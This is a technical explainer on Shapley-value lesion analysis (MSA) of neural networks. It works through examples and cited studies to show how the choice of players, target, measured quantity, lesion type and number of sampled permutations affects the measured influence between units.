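# Shapley-value lesion analysis of influence between units in neural networks, and how it handles direct and indirect effects

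## What multi-site lesioning measures and why single lesions mislead

Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) measures how much each unit of a network contributes to something the network does. The analyst switches off many combinations of units, records an outcome for each combination, and uses these outcomes to compute each unit's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory for dividing a jointly earned sum among the people who earned it. The outcome can be the whole network's performance, such as its points in a video game, or the activity of one unit, in which case the Shapley values measure how strongly each of the other units influences that one. Neuroscientists devised the method for lesion data from animals and for models of nervous systems, and later work extended it to artificial networks, including large language models.

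Influence between units is hard to determine even in an artificial network, where every weight and activation can be inspected. Two units' activities can be correlated because a third unit drives both, so a correlation does not show that either affects the other. A unit can also contribute heavily to the output even though its activity barely changes. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit et al., 2024) describes such a unit in an echo state network (a recurrent network in which only the output weights are trained) that had learned to continue a chaotic time series. Neuron 32 fluctuated only faintly but contributed heavily to the output, because later operations in the network transformed its signal. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (Fakhar, Hadaeghi et al., 2025) reports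 that, in a model of the human cortex, the regions' influence on one another had a correlation of only 0.23 with their functional connectivity, which is the correlation of their recorded activity.

Connection weights are only sometimes a better guide. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and compared each hidden neuron's importance with the average size of its weights. When training included a penalty on large weights, the two agreed well. Without the penalty, in networks of about 50 hidden neurons (just enough for the task), the correlation was close to zero. A weight describes one link, but the link's effect on the target also depends on the target's other inputs and how the target responds. The source may also act through routes that bypass the link.

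### Units, lesions and effects

The obvious remedy is to silence a unit and see what changes. But knowing only whether one unit influences another is not very useful. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, a recorded talk from ICNS Hamburg, reports that every node in a sparsely wired echo state network could influence other nodes, so the useful questions were how much and by what route.

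Some vocabulary helps here. A *unit* is whatever the analyst switches off or observes, for example a neuron, an image filter, a component of a language model or a brain region. A *lesion* is an intervention that removes a unit's effect on the rest of the network, most simply by setting its output to zero. The units that stay intact in a given run form a *coalition*, and the *game* is the rule that gives each coalition $S$ a value $v(S)$. (Game theorists call the units "players"; nothing in the mathematics requires them to want anything.) In a study of influence between units, the *source* is the unit whose influence the analyst measures, the *target* is the unit whose activity she records, and $v(S)$ is that activity. The *marginal contribution* of source $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain it is the change in value when $i$ joins:

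$$\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

A source unit can affect its target through more than one path. Suppose A connects to T both directly and through another unit M, called a *mediator*. Let A's output be 1 and M's output be half of A's, and let T add 0.2 times A's output to 0.6 times M's, which gives 0.5. (The numbers for this and the other small networks below are illustrative.) Silencing A also silences M, so T drops from 0.5 to 0. That drop is the *total effect* of A. Its *direct effect*, carried by A's own connection to T, is 0.2, and its *indirect effect*, which passes through M, is 0.3. These two effects add up to the total because every unit in this network only scales and sums its inputs, but they may not add up in a network whose units have thresholds.

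The literature does not use "direct" and "indirect" consistently. In their brain study, Fakhar and colleagues use "direct influence" to mean a region's influence on any region it connects to directly, including influence that passes through other regions.

### Two sources and one target

Suppose a target T has two sources, A and B. When intact, A delivers an input of 3 and B an input of 2. T has value 1 if the sum of its inputs reaches its threshold, and 0 otherwise. The table gives three versions of this network, which differ only in the threshold.

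| Threshold of T | A alone | B alone | Both | Effect of lesioning only A | Effect of lesioning only B | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2.5 (A decides) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 4 (AND) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

At a threshold of 1, either source alone can keep T on, so each single lesion has an effect of 0. An experimenter who ran only single lesions would conclude that T depends on neither source, although lesioning both silences T. At a threshold of 4, T needs both sources, so each single lesion has an effect of 1, and the effects sum to 2 although T's activity is only 1. The single lesions give a sensible account only in the middle row. The weights are the same in every row, yet B has no effect in the middle row even though its weight is two thirds of A's.

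The case in the first row is common in biology. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, note that knocking out one gene often changes little, possibly because of duplicate genes, alternative pathways or overlapping functions. In stranger cases, a second lesion repairs damage caused by the first. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, describe the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision and a further lesion to the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure) on the other side partly restores it. Comparing single lesions cannot reveal this, however many there are. Zavaglia and colleagues conclude that a strictly correct inference requires all combinations of intact and injured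 regions.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, showed that single lesions can mislead even in a network of only 19 neurons. They evolved the network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, where it averaged 337 points against 148 for random play, and then silenced its neurons one at a time. Silencing neuron 0, which removed all 11 of its connections, did almost nothing. Yet when they cut single connections instead, the most damaging cut was to one of those 11, the loop from neuron 0 back to itself. Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". An input from neuron −4 excited it and the loop inhibited it, so cutting only the loop let neuron 0 overpower the other outputs, and the player froze. The player recovered when they also cut the input from neuron −4. MSA, which covers such joint lesions, ranked neuron 0 first.

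A single lesion correctly measures a unit's marginal contribution to one coalition, the one that contains every other unit. This player does manage without neuron 0, which is useful to know for pruning the network. But the result is misleading when it is used to describe the unit's role in general.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value takes all the coalitions into account. Imagine that the analyst starts with every source lesioned and restores them one by one in some order, crediting each source with the change that its return brings about. She repeats this for every possible order and averages the credits. For $n$ sources there are $n!$ orders, and the Shapley value of source $i$ is

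$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \Delta_i(S_i(R))$$

where $R$ runs over all the orders and $S_i(R)$ is the set of sources that come before $i$ in order $R$.

In the OR network, the two sources can return in either order. If A returns first, T goes from 0 to 1 and A scores 1. T is then already on when B returns, so B scores 0. If B returns first, the scores are reversed, so each source averages (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. In the AND network, the source that returns second scores 1, and the averages are again 1/2 each. The averages add up to the target's activity in both networks, whereas the single-lesion scores did so in neither. But because the averages are the same for both networks, an analyst who wants to know whether two units are redundant or cooperative needs a further measure.

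Adding a third source shows how the averaging works. Let T switch on when A is intact together with at least one of B and C. Of the six orders in which the sources can be restored, A's return switches T on in four (BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA), B's in one (ABC) and C's in one (ACB). The Shapley values of A, B and C are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, whereas single lesions would give 1, 0 and 0. DNA repair in yeast looks somewhat like this. Kaufman and colleagues analyzed knockouts of five genes and found that each of the main repair pathways needed the gene *RAD18*, while three other genes each supported part of the repair alongside it. *RAD18* was one of the two genes with the largest contributions.

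People often describe the Shapley value as an average over all coalitions, which is slightly off. Averaging A's marginal contributions over the four coalitions it can join (none, B, C, and B with C) would give 3/4, and the same procedure would give B and C 1/4 each, for a sum of 5/4. Averaging over orders amounts to something else: first average the marginal contributions within each coalition size, then average across the sizes. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which applies the value to neurons, writes the formula in this form:

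$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \frac{\Delta_i(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

For A the averages at sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1, which gives 2/3 as before. The single-lesion effect is the term for the largest size and has weight $1/n$, so in a large network it makes up a small part of the score. Computing the score exactly with this formula requires every coalition. Ten sources have 1,024 coalitions, and each further source doubles the number, so most studies sample orders instead.

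Scores can be negative. Kaufman and colleagues reanalyzed experiments in which researchers had destroyed sensory neurons of the worm *C. elegans* with a laser. They found that the pair of neurons known as ASH contributed negatively to finding food, meaning that on average the worms did better without it.

### What the axioms mean for a network

Dixit and colleagues state the standard result that the Shapley value is the only way of assigning scores that satisfies a set of four conditions.

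*Efficiency* requires the scores to add up. Within any one order the intermediate values cancel, so the credits sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the value with all the sources intact minus the value with all of them lesioned. Game theorists set $v(\varnothing)$ to zero by definition. A target with a bias or an outside input may stay active with every source gone, and in that case the scores divide up only the difference. Fakhar and Hilgetag read their scores as shares of the 337 points, so that a neuron with a value of 80 would account for a little under a quarter of the performance. (They call this property "additivity", a word that other papers keep for a different axiom.)

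Efficiency also holds at each moment when the outcome is a signal. In their 2024 study, Fakhar and colleagues fed 30 sine waves into one simulated neuron. When the neuron summed them, MSA returned each wave unchanged, and when it doubled the sum, every contribution doubled. When the neuron passed the sum through a hyperbolic tangent, the contributions were distorted but still added up to the output. The distortion differed from what passing each wave through the function separately would have produced.

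*Symmetry* requires equal scores for two sources that add the same amount to every coalition, even if their wiring differs. In the OR network, A's input is 1.5 times B's, but each scores 1/2. The *null player* condition gives a score of 0 to any source that changes nothing in any coalition, like B at the threshold of 2.5. A source that helps in some coalitions and does equal harm in others can also score 0.

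*Additivity* means that the score for a sum of two measured quantities is the sum of their scores. An analyst can therefore compute a source's influence at each of 100 time steps and add the results, or add up the target's activity first and run the analysis once, and get the same answer. The same holds for averages over test inputs, but not for a variance or a maximum.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely even if they are imposed only on the game in question, its subgames (the same game with fewer players) and any games produced by adding and subtracting these. The uniqueness result therefore applies even when an analyst has only one network. It does not establish that an even split between two redundant units describes them well. The Shapley value is usually called "fair", which has a clear meaning when people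 are dividing a bill, but for neurons it is a well-behaved bookkeeping convention.

### From performance to influence

*Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) recounts that Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to estimate in advance a player's prospects in a game with several players. Researchers began using it in lesion studies fifty years later. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, had already given each neuron a contribution value, choosing the values that best predicted how a network would perform after multiple lesions. They tested this on the evolved controllers of simulated agents, and even there, predictions based on single lesions were markedly worse.

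Two members of that team, Isaac Meilijson and Eytan Ruppin, then worked with Alon Keinan, Ben Sandbank and Claus Hilgetag on a version based on axioms. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) presented it as MSA and tried it on a model of the circuit that controls lamprey swimming and on cooling experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains. A companion paper, *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004), dealt with spatial attention in cats.

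The widely used tool SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also uses Shapley values, but it divides a model's prediction among its input features, while MSA divides an outcome among the units inside the network. The two can therefore give quite different scores for the same model without contradicting each other.

All the early work measured performance, or how well the animal, the yeast colony or the simulated agent did. Fakhar and Hilgetag pointed out in 2022 that such scores do not reveal the relations among the units, and proposed repeating the analysis with each node in turn as the target. *Causal influences decouple from their underlying network structure in echo state networks* reports such an analysis for recurrent networks, and the 2025 brain study did the same for 219 regions of the human cortex. The result is an *influence matrix*, a table of the Shapley value of every source for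 every target.

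## Setting up the analysis: players, target, measured quantity and type of lesion

Before the first run, the analyst chooses which units she may lesion (the *players*), where she looks for an effect, what quantity she measures there, and what a lesion does to a unit. These four choices define the game. Changing any of them can change the scores even if the network stays the same, and published studies have combined them quite differently.

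| Study | Players | Target | Measured quantity | Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakhar and Hilgetag | Neurons, or connections | The game player's behavior | Points scored | Silencing the neuron or cutting the connection |
| Fakhar and colleagues, 2024 | 36 units of an echo state network | Output neuron | Output at each time step | Cutting all the unit's connections |
| Fakhar and colleagues, 2025 | 219 brain regions | Each region in turn | Variance of the contribution over time | Cutting all the region's connections |
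| Dixit and colleagues | Hidden neurons | Digit classifier's answers | Accuracy, overall and per digit | Setting the output to zero |
| Dixit and colleagues | 256 experts in a language model | The model's answers | Score on each task | Leaving out the expert's output |
| Dixit and colleagues | 1,987 filters in an image generator | Generated faces | Value of every pixel | Setting the output to zero |

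(An *expert* is one of several parallel sub-networks in a layer of a language model, of which only a few process any given piece of text.)

### Players

Neurons are the obvious players in a small network, but using connections as players gives more detail. Fakhar and Hilgetag analyzed both in their Space Invaders network. When the players were connections, nearly all of neuron 0's credit went to its connection to itself. Neuron −4's negative score came from a single connection, the one through which it excited neuron 0. A connection-level analysis can therefore identify which connections are behind a neuron's score, but it takes more computation because most networks have far more connections than neurons. A neuron's score also need not equal the sum of its connections' scores, since the two analyses are different games.

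Grouping units into layers, clusters or brain regions reduces the number of players, but it can also change the scores of units outside the group. Suppose any one of three sources, A, B and C, is enough to keep a target on. As separate players, they score 1/3 each. If the analyst always lesions B and C together, A and the group score 1/2 each. A's score rises even though its role in the network is the same, so it would be unsafe to compare scores from two studies that divided a brain into different regions.

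Units that the analyst leaves off the list of players stay intact in every run, which also affects the players' scores. In the earlier network, T needs A and at least one of B and C, and the Shapley values of A, B and C were 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If C is not a player, it is always intact, so T needs only A. A then scores 1 and B scores 0, even though B could replace C.

In their brain study, Fakhar and colleagues suggest that when some sources are unobserved, MSA still measures the observed ones precisely and the missing influence forms a separate remainder. This is true of a network that only sums its inputs, but not of the threshold network. There, T is off when A and B are both lesioned, so there is no remainder, and MSA assigns C's credit to A.

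### The target

When the target is the network's output, a single analysis gives each player one score. An influence matrix requires a separate analysis for each target. *Estimate causal influences*, a documentation page for the MSA software package MSApy, uses the example of a chain in which A drives B and B drives C. The matrix can have an entry for A's influence on C even though the two are not directly connected, so it doesn't show which units are wired together.

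The target has to stay intact in every run. Suppose that either A or B can switch the target T on, and the analyst also lists T as a player. The measured activity is then 1 only if T and at least one of A and B are intact. T gets a Shapley value of 2/3 because there is no activity to measure when it is lesioned, and A and B get 1/6 each instead of the 1/2 each that they should get.

Because the analysis never lesions the target, the matrix has no meaningful entry for a unit's influence on itself. To study a loop like the one on neuron 0, an analyst needs to treat connections as the players. In a recurrent network, the intact target also keeps sending signals to the other units, and some of these signals return to it. A source can therefore receive credit for passing the target's own activity back to it.

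The analyst also has to decide what happens when every source is lesioned. MSApy's documentation states that the scores should add up to the target's intact activity, which is true only if the target is inactive without its sources. YANAT, a toolkit by Kayson Fakhar and Shrey Dixit for computing influence matrices of brain networks, simulates a lesion by cutting connections, but each unit keeps its own noise input, so a target with no sources left continues to fluctuate.

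The example in MSApy's documentation avoids the problem by returning 0 for the fully lesioned network without simulating it. This is harmless if the true value is 0. But suppose there are five sources and the target has an activity of 10 on its own. The source restored first in each order then gets credit for the 10. Each source comes first in a fifth of the orders, so every score rises by 2, even for a source with no connection to anything. Simulating the fully lesioned network like any other coalition is safer.

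### The measured quantity

A performance score is usually easy to interpret and lets the analyst rank units by how much they matter for a task, but the scoring rule affects the ranking. When Dixit and colleagues tested a language model on adding and multiplying large numbers, they scored each answer by the number of single-character edits needed to correct it. They rejected squared error because a wrong digit in the millions place would have counted for far more than one in the units place. Under squared error, an expert whose removal occasionally corrupts the first digit would have looked far more important.

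A performance score also reduces everything the network did to one number. Measuring the activity itself at every time step instead gives each source a contribution that varies over time. Fakhar and colleagues developed this approach in their 2024 study. They regard it as complementary to dividing up a performance score, because it divides up the outcome itself rather than a description of it.

The first analysis used the simulated neuron described earlier, which summed 30 sine waves and then either doubled the sum or passed it through a hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Every pairing of five amplitudes between 0.2 and 1.8 with six frequencies between 1 and 8.5 gave one wave. A lesion left one wave out of the sum.

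The tanh function distorted the contributions because it flattens out for large inputs, so the amount one wave adds depends on the size of the others at that moment. With two waves whose values are 1 and 0.5, the output is tanh(1.5), or 0.905, and averaging over the two orders of adding the waves gives contributions of 0.602 and 0.303. When the values are 1 and −0.5, the output is 0.462 and the contributions are 0.843 and −0.381. The first wave's contribution changes even though its value stays the same, so no formula that uses only a source's own activity could recover its contribution.

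#### The echo state network

Fakhar and colleagues then turned to their echo state network, whose contributions they could not predict. It had 36 internal tanh units and learned to continue a Mackey–Glass series, a chaotic signal generated by an equation with a time delay. During training, a 2,500-step series drove the units through feedback connections from the output neuron, and linear regression set the weights of the readout, the layer that combines the units' activities into the output. The researchers then disconnected the series, and the network generated the continuation from its own feedback. Its mean squared error over a 500-step test was 0.0049.

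The players were the 36 internal units, and the measured quantity was the output at each time step. At every step the 36 contributions added up to the output, as the efficiency axiom requires. A unit's activity was a poor guide to its contribution. The researchers had expected a good guide, though not an exact match. Unit 32, the earlier example of a faint signal with a large contribution, had an activity between −0.0003 and 0.007. The correlation between activity and contribution was positive for some units, negative for others and absent for at least one. The three units illustrating these cases had very similar activity but quite different contributions.

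The readout explains some of this, because the output is a weighted sum of the units' activities. A large weight magnifies a faint signal, and a negative weight reverses it. Unit 22, which had the largest readout weight, varied little in activity and a lot in contribution, while unit 12, with the smallest, showed the opposite pattern. But magnifying or reversing a signal cannot reduce a perfect correlation to zero. Fakhar and colleagues attribute the difference between activity and contribution to changes in how the remaining units interact after a lesion.

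The retraining and the task both complicate the interpretation. The researchers retrained the readout after each lesion to keep the network stable, so a unit's contribution reflects what changes after the remaining readout weights have adjusted, which may differ from what the unit did in the intact network. They report that retraining did not affect the overall pattern, which also appeared in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. The task involves a chaotic system, in which small differences grow. A lesioned network may therefore produce a reasonable signal that is out of step with the intact one, and some of a unit's contribution late in the series may reflect timing. Timing is less of a concern in a second network of 100 units, which generated sine waves at a frequency set by its input, because the exact course of the signal did not matter. Its units' activity and contributions also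 diverged.

As a control, the researchers ran the procedure without lesioning anything. Every contribution was zero at every time step, as expected, because both sides of each comparison came from the same network. This shows that the procedure does not produce spurious contributions, but it does not test whether cutting a unit's connections is a good way to remove it.

#### Summarizing a contribution over time

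Contributions for every source, target and time step are hard to interpret together, so analysts usually reduce each time series to one number. Averaging over time preserves the sum and the sign, but it is uninformative for a signal that fluctuates around a constant level. In their brain model, Fakhar and colleagues instead used the variance of each contribution over time, but warn that variance may be a poor indicator in networks with inhibitory connections.

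A small example shows what is lost. Let A contribute 2, −2, 2, −2 to the target over four time steps, and let B contribute −1, 1, −1, 1. The target's activity is their sum, 1, −1, 1, −1. The variance of A's contribution is 4 and that of B's is 1, which makes 5, but the target's variance is only 1. B's score of 1 also gives no hint that B opposes A throughout. In general,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\gamma_A + \gamma_B) = \operatorname{Var}(\gamma_A) + \operatorname{Var}(\gamma_B) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma_A, \gamma_B)$$

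so the separate variances add up to the total only when the contributions are uncorrelated (here the last term is −4).

An analyst who is interested in fluctuations can avoid this by defining each coalition's value as the variance of the target's activity when that coalition is intact, then computing Shapley values as usual. A alone gives a variance of 4, B alone 1, and both together 1. A therefore scores (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and B scores (1 − 3)/2 = −1. The scores add up to the target's variance with both intact, and B's negative score correctly shows that it dampens the fluctuations. However, the scores no longer describe what happened at any particular moment.

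#### Random noise

If a simulation includes random noise, the intact and lesioned runs must share the same noise. If each run drew its own noise with a variance of 1, the difference between two runs would have a variance of 2 even if the lesioned source had no influence. Averaging over many orders shrinks this error, but a summary such as the variance cannot be negative, so a source with no influence would still receive a positive score. The control run without lesions is a good test for this mistake, because its contributions would no longer be zero.

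The example in YANAT's instructions draws the noise once, from a fixed seed, and passes the same array to every lesioned run. The resulting scores describe the network under that noise, so the analysis is worth repeating with other draws.

If the analyst cannot use the same noise in every run, as with chance events in a video game, each coalition needs more runs. *Working with groundtruth models*, another page of MSApy's documentation, analyzes a toy system in which certain elements should matter equally. The analysis identified the right elements but gave them unequal scores, which the documentation suggests was due to noise in the measured performance and in the estimate.

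### The lesion

Setting a unit's output to zero usually has the same effect on the rest of the network as cutting all its connections, because the units downstream receive nothing from it either way. Cutting only the incoming connections is different, since a unit with a bias or its own noise source would keep sending signals. It is harder to decide whether receiving nothing is a sensible stand-in for the unit's absence.

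Suppose that in ordinary use A's output always lies between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5, and that T switches on only if A's output falls below 1. T is then never on. Zeroing A switches T on, so A scores −1, which marks it as a unit that suppresses T. Replacing A's output with its mean leaves T off, so A scores 0. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Zeroing shows what would happen if A were gone, which an engineer who wants to delete A needs to know. Mean replacement shows whether the variation in A's output affects T. An analyst studying how the network processes its normal inputs may learn little from zeroing A, because those inputs never produce that state.

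MSA is more prone to this problem than single lesions are. When a source's turn comes in a random order, on average half of the other sources are still lesioned, so most comparisons involve a heavily damaged network. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* notes that in living brains, too, adding or removing activity may force the brain into an unnatural state. It also points out that much the same doubt applies to the artificial stimuli used in ordinary laboratory experiments, which few researchers would give up.

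#### How well different replacements work

The value that replaces a missing one is called a *baseline*. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, compared several baselines for image classifiers, where the players are parts of the input image rather than hidden units. They treated a classifier's output as a sum of effects, each from a pattern that contributes only when all its parts are present. A bird's head, for example, might need a forehead, eyes and a beak. Masking the forehead should remove the effect of every pattern that includes it, without creating new patterns. They scored each baseline with a ratio that includes both the effects that remained and the new ones that appeared, so lower is better.

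| Baseline | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small color photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean over the data | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values drawn to fit the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zero was by far the worst baseline for the digits, but it beat both the mean and blurring for the photographs, so none of the simple baselines is a safe default. The learned baseline did best on both, but this is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems, because Ren and colleagues designed it to meet the criterion that the ratio measures.

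They also show how badly a wrong baseline can distort Shapley values. Let the output be $(x-2)(y-3)$, with $x = 3$ and $y = 4$, which gives 1. The natural baselines are 2 for $x$ and 3 for $y$, since either one makes the output zero, and with these the two inputs score 1/2 each. With a baseline of 1 for both inputs, $x$ scores −1 and $y$ scores 0. With a baseline of 0 for both, they score −3 and −2. Each pair of scores satisfies all the axioms, because each is the Shapley value of a different game.

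These results concern pixels and may not carry over to hidden units. Many hidden units output exactly zero much of the time, so zero is an ordinary state for them. A reasonable first step is to record each unit's activity on typical inputs and check whether zero falls within its range.

#### What the alternatives cost

Computing the mean takes only one pass over a set of typical inputs, but the unit may never output that value. For example, a unit that always outputs either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5, which is as unnatural as any other value it never outputs. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest injecting noise into the unit instead, which destroys the information it carries without silencing it. The analyst must then choose the size of the noise and use the same noise across runs.

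Resampling replaces a lesioned unit's output with its output on another input chosen at random, so every value is one that the unit really produces. The combination of values may still be unnatural, because the lesioned units respond to one input and the intact units to another. If each lesioned unit takes its value from a different input, the lesioned units' values are also inconsistent with one another. Resampling also changes what the scores add up to. With every source lesioned, the target responds to inputs unrelated to the current one, so the scores add up to the difference between the target's activity on the current input and its typical activity. A unit with the same output on every input scores 0, even if the network depends on it heavily.

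The main drawback of resampling is the extra computation. One random replacement gives a poor estimate of a coalition's value, so the analyst has to average over several. With 20 replacements per coalition, the analysis takes 20 times as many runs.

The analyst can also choose replacements that fit the intact units, as in the fourth row of the table. This *conditional* baseline avoids many of the unnatural combinations, but it requires a model of how the units' activities vary together, and Ren and colleagues describe a trade-off between such a model's accuracy and the computation it requires. It can also hide real influence. If two units always have the same output, the analyst can predict either from the other, so lesioning only one leaves its value unchanged. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) makes a related criticism of baselines for input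 features. It argues that conditional baselines ignore the causal structure behind the data, as do *marginal* baselines, which draw replacements without regard to the features that remain. In a simulated network, the analyst knows that structure from the wiring, so she can replace one unit's output and recompute everything downstream without guessing how the other units would respond.

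## Estimating influence by sampling permutations, and what it costs

With 20 sources, an exact Shapley value would take 1,048,576 runs, so most MSA studies estimate it from a random sample of the orders (permutations) in which the sources can fail. For one target, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the intact network and record the target's activity.
2. Draw a random order of the sources.
3. Lesion the first source in the order, run the network and record the target again. Then lesion the next source as well, keeping the earlier lesions in place, and continue until every source is out.
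4. Credit each source with the target's activity just before its lesion minus the activity just after it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random orders.
6. Average each source's credits over all the orders.

The Shapley value is defined by restoring sources one by one, but removing them in the opposite order passes through the same coalitions and gives the same credits. All orders are equally likely to be drawn, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average, however few orders the analyst draws.

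Any one estimate can still be well off. In the earlier network where T is on when A is intact together with at least one of B and C, the exact values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Suppose the analyst draws three orders:

| Order of lesioning | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A's score happens to be exact, while B's is twice what it should be and C appears to do nothing.

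For an order of $n$ sources, lesioning them one after another without restoring any takes $n$ runs rather than $2n$, because the run after one lesion is also the run before the next. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) point out in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* that the same order can be used to estimate the Shapley value of every player (here, each source) without weakening the error bound for any of them.

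MSApy also avoids repeating coalitions. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, it draws all the orders first, lists the coalitions they pass through and runs each distinct coalition once. With four players, 1,000 orders need only 16 runs. This saves few runs in a large network, where two random orders rarely share a coalition except near the start and the end. Reusing results also requires that a coalition always give the same result. If the outcome is noisy, the error in a single run affects every order that passes through that coalition.

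### Filling the influence matrix

An influence matrix needs these scores for every target. In a recurrent network, each target requires its own set of orders, because it must stay intact while the analyst lesions everything else. *Estimate causal influences* warns that filling the matrix for a network with $N$ nodes takes $N$ times as long as an ordinary analysis of that network.

This is somewhat wasteful. A run that leaves 100 of 200 units intact gives a valid measurement for each of those 100 units as a target. Permutation sampling cannot easily use these measurements because it needs a full chain of runs for each target. A method that treats coalitions one at a time could use them.

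In a feedforward network, a unit's output never returns to it, so lesioning the unit cannot change its inputs. The analyst can therefore record the unit's activity before replacing it with zero for the layers downstream, and the recorded value is what the intact unit would have produced. One set of runs is then enough for every target, and extra targets require only more storage. In the simplest case, the analyst lesions the units of one layer and records all the units in later layers at once.

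### The number of runs

| Analysis | Runs per input |
|---|---|
| Exact values, 20 sources, one target | 1,048,576 |
| 1,000 orders, 20 sources, one target | 20,000 |
| Single lesions of a layer of 4,096 units | about 4,100 |
| 1,000 orders of the same layer, all later units as targets | about 4.1 million |
| 1,000 orders per target in a recurrent network of 4,096 units | about 16.8 billion |

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible because the number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of sources. The MSApy page gives the example of a brain divided into 52 regions, which has about 4.5 quadrillion coalitions. At a millisecond each, they would take more than 140,000 years. With sampling, the number of forward passes is roughly the number of sources times the number of orders drawn, so 1,000 orders take 1,000 times as long as single lesions. At 10 milliseconds per forward pass,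 single lesions of the 4,096 units take 41 seconds for one input, and the sampled analysis takes over 11 hours. Averaging over 100 inputs takes 100 times as long, unless the hardware can process them together.

Fakhar and colleagues report the most lesions in this literature. Their model of the human cortex had 219 targets with 218 sources each, and they used 1,000 orders per target and 10 repetitions, which comes to roughly 480 million lesions. They ran the same number on a nonlinear version of the model, on each of two versions with shuffled wiring, and in a test with the connections between regions switched off. A more realistic model was so slow that they ran one repetition instead of 10. In total, they ran about 7.2 billion lesions for the human brain on a computing cluster, two thirds of them to check whether 1,000 orders were enough.

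A language model has far more parts, but the computing time depends on how many of them the analyst treats as players. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts in a model with 56 billion parameters, which required 256,000 lesioned models. The analysis took just under nine days on one graphics processor, or about three seconds per lesioned model. They reached this speed by reducing the model's weights to 4-bit precision, so the scores strictly describe the compressed model.

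### How many permutations are enough

Each credit is a random draw, since it depends on a random order, and the Shapley value is the mean of all possible draws. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from that mean. If a source's marginal contributions span a range of width $r$, then after $m$ orders the estimate $\hat\gamma$ satisfies

$$P(|\hat\gamma - \gamma| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)$$

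Maleki and colleagues set the right-hand side to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solve for the number of orders:

$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a range of width 1, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives $\ln(40)/0.005$, or about 740 orders for one source. To be 95% confident about all 4,096 sources at once, the analyst can allow each a failure probability of $0.05/4096$, so that the probabilities sum to no more than 0.05. This raises the requirement to about 2,400 orders. The number of orders grows slowly with the size of the network, although each order also takes more runs in a larger network. Halving the error requires four times as many orders.

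These figures are easy to misapply because a target whose activity lies between 0 and 1 can have marginal contributions anywhere from −1 to 1 if some sources excite it and others inhibit it. That range has width 2, so the two requirements become about 2,950 and 9,600 orders.

An error of 0.05 may also be much larger than the scores themselves. If 4,096 sources share a total of 1, the average score is about 0.00024, some 200 times smaller than the permitted error. The worst case is a target that is either on or off and receives no inhibition. In each order, the removal of exactly one source switches the target off, and that source gets all the credit. After 1,000 orders, at least 3,096 sources will therefore score exactly zero, whatever their true influence. Graded activity spreads the credit from each order over many sources, so the problem is usually milder, but sampling 1,000 orders works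 much better for finding a few dominant units than for ranking the rest.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the least favorable distribution within the range, but the marginal contributions of most sources vary less than that. When their variance $\sigma^2$ is known, Maleki and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality instead, which requires $\sigma^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ orders. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence needs only 80 orders. In practice the analyst has to estimate the variance from the same sample, so *Neuron Shapley* uses an empirical Bernstein bound, which combines the observed variance with a correction for having estimated it. The estimates were still closer to the reference values than this bound implied.

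### Testing for convergence

*Estimate causal influences* recommends about 1,000 permutations, but says this number comes from experience, not a systematic test. It also suggests checking that the scores sum to the target's intact activity, and lists too few permutations as one possible cause of a mismatch. In a deterministic network, this check cannot detect too few permutations, because the credits already sum to the right total after a single order, as in every row of the three-order example. A mismatch points to randomness in the simulation, a mistake in the code, or a target that stays active without its sources.

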